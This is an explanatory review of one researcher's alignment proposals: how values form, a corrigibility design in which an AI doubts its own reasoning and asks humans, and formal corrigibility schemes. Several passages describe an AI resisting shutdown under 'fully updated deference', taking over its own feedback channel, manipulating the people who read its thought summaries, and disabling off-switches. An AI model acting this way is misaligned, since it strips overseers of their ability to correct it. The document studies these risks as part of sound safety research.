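Ruthenis developed a related thesis in an entry for the AI Alignment Awards, a competition that offered up to $100,000 for progress on two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, which *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* defines as when an AI remains capable outside its training conditions but pursues the wrong goal there. Akash (2023), in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, reported 118 submissions and said Ruthenis won $11,000, the largest prize in the goal misgeneralization category.

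Ruthenis argues that a system usually learns an upstream correlate of its training goal, something earlier in the causal chain that tends to bring the goal about. Human love for children, for example, is an upstream correlate of passing on genes. Each value the system learns also depends on the values it already has, so nobody can predict the final set without following the process step by step. Ruthenis supplied a mathematical framework for the correlates but only sketched one for this path-dependence. An improved framework might let developers calculate how to train an AI to acquire the values they want.

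That hope is hard to reconcile with *Value Formation*, in which Ruthenis suspects that any plan relying on well-chosen starting values is doomed. The entry also covers which values training produces, but gives no separate reason to think an agent later merges them into one. Wentworth, who judged the entry, praised an "unusually strong grasp" of upstream correlates but did not find the proposal particularly promising, and noted that Ruthenis recognised this.

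### The later revision

Ruthenis abandoned a central part of the 2022 argument in a comment on *Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023), a post by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo that had appeared by 27 October 2023. The post describes a process much like value compilation, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that is useful. Ngo thinks shard theorists neglect this possibility. In shard terms, a coalition of shards might leave some of its members with almost no power.

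Ngo expects AIs to balance simplifying their values against preserving the values they already have, which Ngo calls conservatism. Early AGIs may be more conservative than people, because human brains are more constrained in size and data than artificial networks and so need simplicity more. Some simplifications would be welcome. For example, obedience and human morality might combine into doing what a person would have wanted under ideal conditions.

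Ruthenis replied that an earlier model of theirs had been "basically identical", but needed a drive to compile strong enough to crush the agent's other values. They still found the old explanation of this drive's origin plausible, but "highly convoluted" and no longer necessary. People mostly systematise their values when they do moral philosophy, which has little to do with how training adjusts a network. An agent that values three things for their own sake has no reason to start valuing a fourth that summarises them. It might use the summary for quick decisions, but it would keep checking the results against the original three.

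The new explanation relies on the levels of the world-model. Higher levels have fewer variables. Individual people make up social groups, and groups make up countries. An agent that often thinks about countries needs to know what its concern for individuals implies at that level, so it works this out once and stores the answer. In simplified symbols, the calculation is:

u′(e) = E[u(x) | e]

Here e is a higher-level state of affairs (such as a prosperous economy), x is a lower-level detail, and u is how much the agent values that detail. The value of e is the average value of the details, weighted by how likely each is when e holds.

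Suppose an agent cares only about whether Alice and Bob are well, and counts one point for each. In a boom, Alice has a 90% chance of being well and Bob 80%, so the boom is worth 1.7 points. In a slump, the chances are 60% and 50%, so the slump is worth 1.1. The agent therefore works for a boom, and millions of strangers benefit. But if it learned that the boom would ruin both Alice and Bob, it would immediately oppose it. Ruthenis says that an ideal agent never forgets which of its values are only means, but that humans do, and that the more they think at a large scale, the more they drift towards values at that scale.

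Ngo answered that higher-level ideas often change the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had a confused notion that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, and evolutionary theory changed what "fitness" meant. Moral rules can be just as unclear. Someone may think it right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley but wrong to push a person onto the tracks, while also believing that using a lever is morally no different from using one's hands. An agent can keep such rules, which give no clear answer in many cases, or simplify them, which may change them a great deal. Ngo expected capable minds to notice and correct thinking that makes no sense.

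Ruthenis thought this mixed up two processes. An agent may have to change its values when it discovers that one of its concepts was confused, but not when it learns the wider context of something it already understood correctly. A person who wants a gear to turn once a minute has no reason to want anything different after learning what the whole machine does. Ruthenis accepted that a preference for simplicity has some effect, but doubted that it is usually strong enough to override other values, since "the simplest values are no values".

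The revision removes much of the original case against the shard plan. Under the new account, if an AI values humans for their own sake and has a clear concept of them, a broader abstraction gives it no reason to trade them away. The vain man becomes an example of human drift rather than of what a capable agent would do.

The plan is open to other objections. Ruthenis thinks an agent may delete a value that its other values always outvote. A psychopath who loves money and power might train himself out of a slight urge to kill in public because he would never act on it. A weak concern for humans could disappear in the same way, so that shard would have to be strong enough to win sometimes. Ngo's point about unclear concepts also applies, since, as one commenter observed, it is hard to say what counts as a human. And an AI that keeps learning after deployment might drift as people do, while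 one with fixed parameters would be closer to Ruthenis's ideal agent.

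## The proposal for an AI that doubts its own reasoning

Ruthenis did not trust training to give an AI good values, so *Value Formation* ends with a plan to erase whatever values training has produced and connect the planner directly to the AI's concept of human values or of corrigibility. Engineers would stop training as soon as general-purpose search formed. They would then have to tell the network's heuristics apart from its world-model and planner, and erase all the heuristics and nothing else. After that, the AI would improve itself.

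The AI would lose all the knowledge stored only in its heuristics, such as the camper's alarm at crunching sounds. Greedy training would never make a change that caused this loss, but engineers could, and Ruthenis expects the planner to build new heuristics afterwards. More worryingly, the erasure might destroy something the planner needs. The planner solves whatever problem it is given, so it needs some other machinery to supply a sensible next problem when it finishes one. Ruthenis suggests engineers might have to preserve this machinery or write it by hand, but had not worked out how hard that would be.

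Engineers would also have to act just after the planner forms, "and ideally not a moment later". Ruthenis considered letting the AI compile its own values first and then replacing them, but thought that an AI able to finish compiling them would be superintelligent and would defeat the attempt.

### Redirecting the planner

The core of this plan comes from Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Wentworth argues that with good enough interpretability tools, engineers could find the AI's concept of the intended goal, find its search process, and make the concept the target of the search. They would change only the outermost search, so the AI could still set itself smaller problems along the way. This would eliminate inner misalignment, since engineers wouldn't rely on training to instil the goal.

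Someone would still have to choose the target. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He wanted a target that "fails gracefully". That is a reason to prefer corrigibility to human values as the target, since an AI with a roughly correct idea of corrigibility might still let people fix the error.

Redirecting a planner could also make it much less capable. One commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches quickly because it has specialised heuristics for telling which moves are likely to win. If its goal became keeping as many pawns as possible, those heuristics would be useless. A later critique, *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, adds that an AI's concept of what people care about might be very fuzzy. *Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* relies less on finding a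 ready-made concept, because Ruthenis tries to build corrigible behaviour out of smaller parts.

### Why uncertainty about goals is not enough

Ruthenis took the specification for this behaviour from Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which describes an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the research institute MIRI. The AI is supposed to see itself as its programmers see it, and therefore ask before doing anything drastic.

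Making the AI unsure of its goal, the obvious approach, is not enough, because the AI can average over the possible goals and take the action with the best average result. If it believes that the answer is in its programmers' heads, it has a reason to take the programmers apart to find it. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that allows for the possibility that its whole method of learning from the programmers is wrong, and therefore lets them observe and correct it. This attitude might have a simple core that even aliens building an AI would want. But Arbital recommends it only as a second line of defence, alongside specific safeguards such as a suspend button.

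The trouble with ordinary uncertainty is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that thinks humans want either red paperclips or yellow staples, with equal probability. To use invented numbers, suppose the AI scores one point for making the right product. If it guesses, it expects half a point. If it lets humans switch it off, they will pursue what they really want, which the AI expects to be worth 0.6 points by its own standard, so shutdown is better than guessing. But the AI can also refuse to shut down, find out which product humans want, and make it. Even if it loses 0.1 points by finding out, it expects to score 0.9, so it resists shutdown. If humans in fact want neither product, they can no longer correct the AI.

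Stuart Russell, whose research centre CHAI works on AIs that learn human preferences in this way, replied that the AI in the example gives no probability to what humans really want. He argued that an AI that gave it some probability would keep asking and act cautiously. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops deferring once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it can foresee this and resist shutdown in advance. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up permanently wrong about what humans want.

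### How the design works

Ruthenis tries to avoid the problem by making the AI doubt its reasoning as well as its goals. Engineers would start with an AI of roughly human ability, find its planner and surround it with hand-written code. Ruthenis assumes the AI already has a mechanism that summarises what the planner is doing and feeds the summary back to it. Such a mechanism would help an AI improve its planning, and humans seem to have one. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis suspects that it produces people's self-awareness and sense of free will.

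Whenever the planner finishes a plan, the new code reads the summary and estimates how likely the reasoning is to be sound and aligned. The estimate starts from the validity prior, which engineers add to the world-model and set low for every kind of thought. If the estimate is too low, the AI has to consult humans through a fixed channel, which could be as simple as a text file. It then uses their answer to change how it reasons. For example, it might change how it turns a human command into a problem for the planner, adjust a concept in its world-model, or leave notes for itself in memory. The hand-written code mostly hands this work to the planner as further problems, such as how aligned a thought process is, so the same planner makes the plans, judges them and words the questions.

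Suppose a hospital asks such an AI to cut its electricity bill, and the AI plans to switch off some refrigerators overnight. Ruthenis gives no figures, but suppose the validity prior is 5% and the AI acts only on reasoning it rates at 90% or more. It rates this plan at 5%, so it has to ask humans first. But it also has to plan what to include in the question and how to word it. It rates that plan at 5% too, so it has to ask how to ask. The same happens with every further plan, so the AI never asks the humans anything.

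Ruthenis's solution is for humans to break the loop by hand. They read the AI's first request from the summary inside the network, check that it is not a trick, and let it through however clumsy it is. The AI then needs a plan for acting on their answer, but that plan also rates 5%, so the AI gets stuck again. The humans read and criticise several of these plans and force through the first good one. Their methods can be slow because they are needed only at the beginning. Ruthenis hopes the summaries will be easier to read than the rest of the network, since the AI has condensed them for its own use. However, a format that suits the AI's planner may not suit a human.

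Suppose that after many rounds the AI rates its way of asking and its way of acting on answers at 95%. It still rates the refrigerator plan at 5%, so it describes the plan to the humans in plain language. They reply that the refrigerators contain vaccines. The AI now understands its task as cutting the bill without spoiling anything, and proposes dimming the corridor lights at night. After the humans have approved this and many similar plans, the AI rates plans about lighting at 92% and stops asking about them. When it first thinks of renegotiating the hospital's electricity contract, it rates that plan at 5%, so it asks again.

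Engineers could avoid the endless loop by giving the planner a perfect specification of an honest request for feedback. They would then not have to translate summaries by hand, but they would need to express "translate your thoughts honestly" in the AI's internal language. Ruthenis thinks this may be easier than specifying human values.

### Whether doubt keeps the AI deferring

At first, the design blocks the move that defeats ordinary uncertainty, which is to refuse shutdown and study humans on its own. The AI gives that plan the same 5% rating as any other. Studying humans would not raise the rating, because only answers from the feedback channel count as evidence about the AI's reasoning.

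But the AI is supposed to ask less often as humans approve more of its reasoning, and eventually to stop asking even how to interpret their feedback. From then on, it defers only about unfamiliar thoughts, so the design depends on which thoughts it counts as similar. For example, after humans approve many plans that save their time by shortening questions, the AI might plan to save more of their time by answering routine questions on their behalf. The new plan has the same purpose as the old ones, but it removes human control. If the AI judges similarity by purpose, it may rate the plan at 92% and take over its own feedback channel without asking.

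Ruthenis asks for "some sensible definition of similarity" but does not supply one. The AI would propose a measure, and humans would approve it during the early stage, when they are still reading its thoughts by hand. They could test the measure only on cases they thought of, and they are likely to miss the dangerous ones. An AI with a bad measure would be confident in a faulty method of learning from its programmers, which is the failure Yudkowsky wanted to prevent.

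The design therefore moves much of the difficulty into the similarity measure, but this may still be progress. If the measure is too strict, the AI asks unnecessary questions, which wastes time but is safe. Engineers can deliberately make the measure too strict, whereas there is no obviously safe direction to err in when specifying human values.

The AI also doubts its reasoning only after the fact. According to *Value Formation*, when people examine their own thinking, a further process does the examining, and nothing observes the outermost one. Similarly, whatever judges a summary has not yet had its own reasoning judged. Because the check happens only after the planner has finished, a plan could do harm through the summary itself, for instance by including something that manipulates or hacks whoever reads it. Ruthenis relies on the AI being too weak to do this at first, and on it no longer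 wanting to by the time it can.

### Weaknesses and objections

*Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* lists several further problems. The AI must be clever enough to propose good ways of asking and learning, which is less likely if humans intervene early, but not clever enough to escape, which is harder to ensure if they intervene late. Humans must also be able to recognise a good proposal. Ruthenis hopes that some proposals will be hard to invent but easy to check, and notes that they need to work only at the AI's current level, because a corrected AI could help with the next step. As the AI's thoughts become stranger, its translations might leave out important things. Ruthenis expects the AI to notice that a thought is unfamiliar and ask how to translate it, which again requires a good similarity measure.

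Further training by the usual method might break the added machinery, so the AI might have to improve in some other way. Ruthenis also had no good way to specify whom the AI should obey. An AI that defers to whatever appears in a text file would obey anyone who can write to that file, possibly including itself.

Ruthenis nevertheless thought the design might be "a significant simplification of the problem". One commenter asked why and raised four objections. Developers would have to know they were about to reach AGI before the system became superintelligent. They would also need nearly perfect interpretability, the right translation to start the process, and the right measure of similarity between thoughts. A mistake in either of the last two could be dangerous. The commenter thought many other approaches did not have these requirements.

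Ruthenis replied that the two of them probably disagreed about which other approaches could work. Ruthenis thought any workable approach would have to aim the AI at humans in some precise way, and that ordinary training was too crude to do this. Ruthenis had looked for a way around the problem of starting the process but had not found one, and conceded that another difficulty, apparently the similarity measure, was unique to this approach. If Ruthenis is right about ordinary training, the need for interpretability doesn't count against this design in particular, though the similarity measure is still an extra difficulty.

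Another commenter disliked the phase in which the AI doubts everything at once, and would have given up some corrigibility for an AI with better values. They preferred a more naturally self-reflective AI that uses its whole model of the world to think about itself, whereas in Ruthenis's design engineers direct some parts of the AI to examine others. A self-reflective AI would need less sweeping doubt, though the commenter acknowledged that their real objection might be to redirecting the planner at all.

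The closest thing to these summaries in existing AI is the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. The similarity is only partial, because written reasoning is part of the model's output, and models can solve some problems without it. Ruthenis's summaries are supposed to come from an internal mechanism that records the planner's work whether or not the AI writes anything. But if a capable planner can work without leaving a full record, the added code has no reliable record to judge.

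### From readable thoughts to readable world-models

Two months after the corrigibility post, Ruthenis reduced how much of the AI's mind engineers would have to understand. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argued that they could concentrate on the world-model and leave the AI's goals and thoughts opaque. Every other part of the AI has to use the world-model, so the world-model's concepts should have a consistent format, and engineers who worked out the format could read all of them. They could then keep the world-model, discard everything else, and train or write a new planner to use it. This would remove the AI's proto-values without anyone having to identify each one. Engineers could still aim for corrigibility, either as a concept in the world-model or as a hand-built arrangement.

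The evidence from existing models was mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but did not mention the tower when discussing Rome. A unified world-model would have connected the two. Ruthenis thought that such a world-model might become useful only in more capable AIs, or that existing models might already have one that researchers had not yet found.

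The 2025 *Research Agenda* proposes building a powerful world-model instead of an agent. People could read the world-model like a large computer program and use its knowledge to solve alignment or enhance human intelligence. Ruthenis wanted to avoid "the instability of value reflection", the process that *Value Formation* had tried to describe. The method would search for the shortest description of a large body of data in a language people can read, such as Python. Ruthenis expects a short description to state each general pattern only once, which would give the world-model a clear structure. Ruthenis optimistically estimated three to five years, but the agenda still lacked a solid plan for dividing the data into suitable sets.

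Some commenters doubted that a good world-model could exist without an agent. One argued that a person could study wrinkled shirts forever, so a mind needs to want something in order to know what is worth learning. Ruthenis answered that people could choose what the model learns by selecting its data. Another commenter pointed out that a model of the world includes the agents in it, and that a simulated agent might try to influence the people running the simulation. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, for instance by modelling only physics or biology.

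### Formal proposals for corrigibility

Other researchers have tried to make AI corrigible without reading its thoughts. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, rewrites an AI's goal so that it has no reason to resist changes. The agent gets a free option to reject an update to its goal. Each action earns what the agent predicts it would achieve under the original goal if it rejected updates, plus a small bonus for accepting them. In simplified symbols:

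R(a, i) = Q(a, reject) + δi

Here a is an action, Q is its predicted value under the original goal, δ is the bonus, and i is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them. Suppose that completing a task is worth 10, unplugging the off-switch lowers the value by 1, and the bonus is 0.1. Leaving the switch alone and accepting updates scores 10.1. Leaving it alone and rejecting them scores 10, and unplugging it scores at most 9.1. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone and accepts updates.

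Hudson tested this in a small grid world where an agent could disable tiles that might shut it down. The agent with the rewritten goal usually disabled only the tile that gave improper commands, while the alternatives almost never did so. This agent's willingness to accept correction doesn't depend on uncertainty, so it doesn't disappear as the agent learns more. But the agent may do permanent damage before anyone sends an update, a risk that Ruthenis's design reduces by making the AI ask first.

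Nayebi also makes the agent ask for approval before acting. In the simplest version, the agent gets +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it or switching itself off. These scores outweigh any reward from the task, so the agent always waits. Approval of one action never covers the next, so the agent needs no measure of similarity, but its overseers have to answer far more questions. Nayebi proves that such an agent does no harm on average if switching it off is harmless and its overseers switch it off whenever they have reason to expect its action to be worse than shutdown. Overseers who approve requests without reading them would not meet the second condition.
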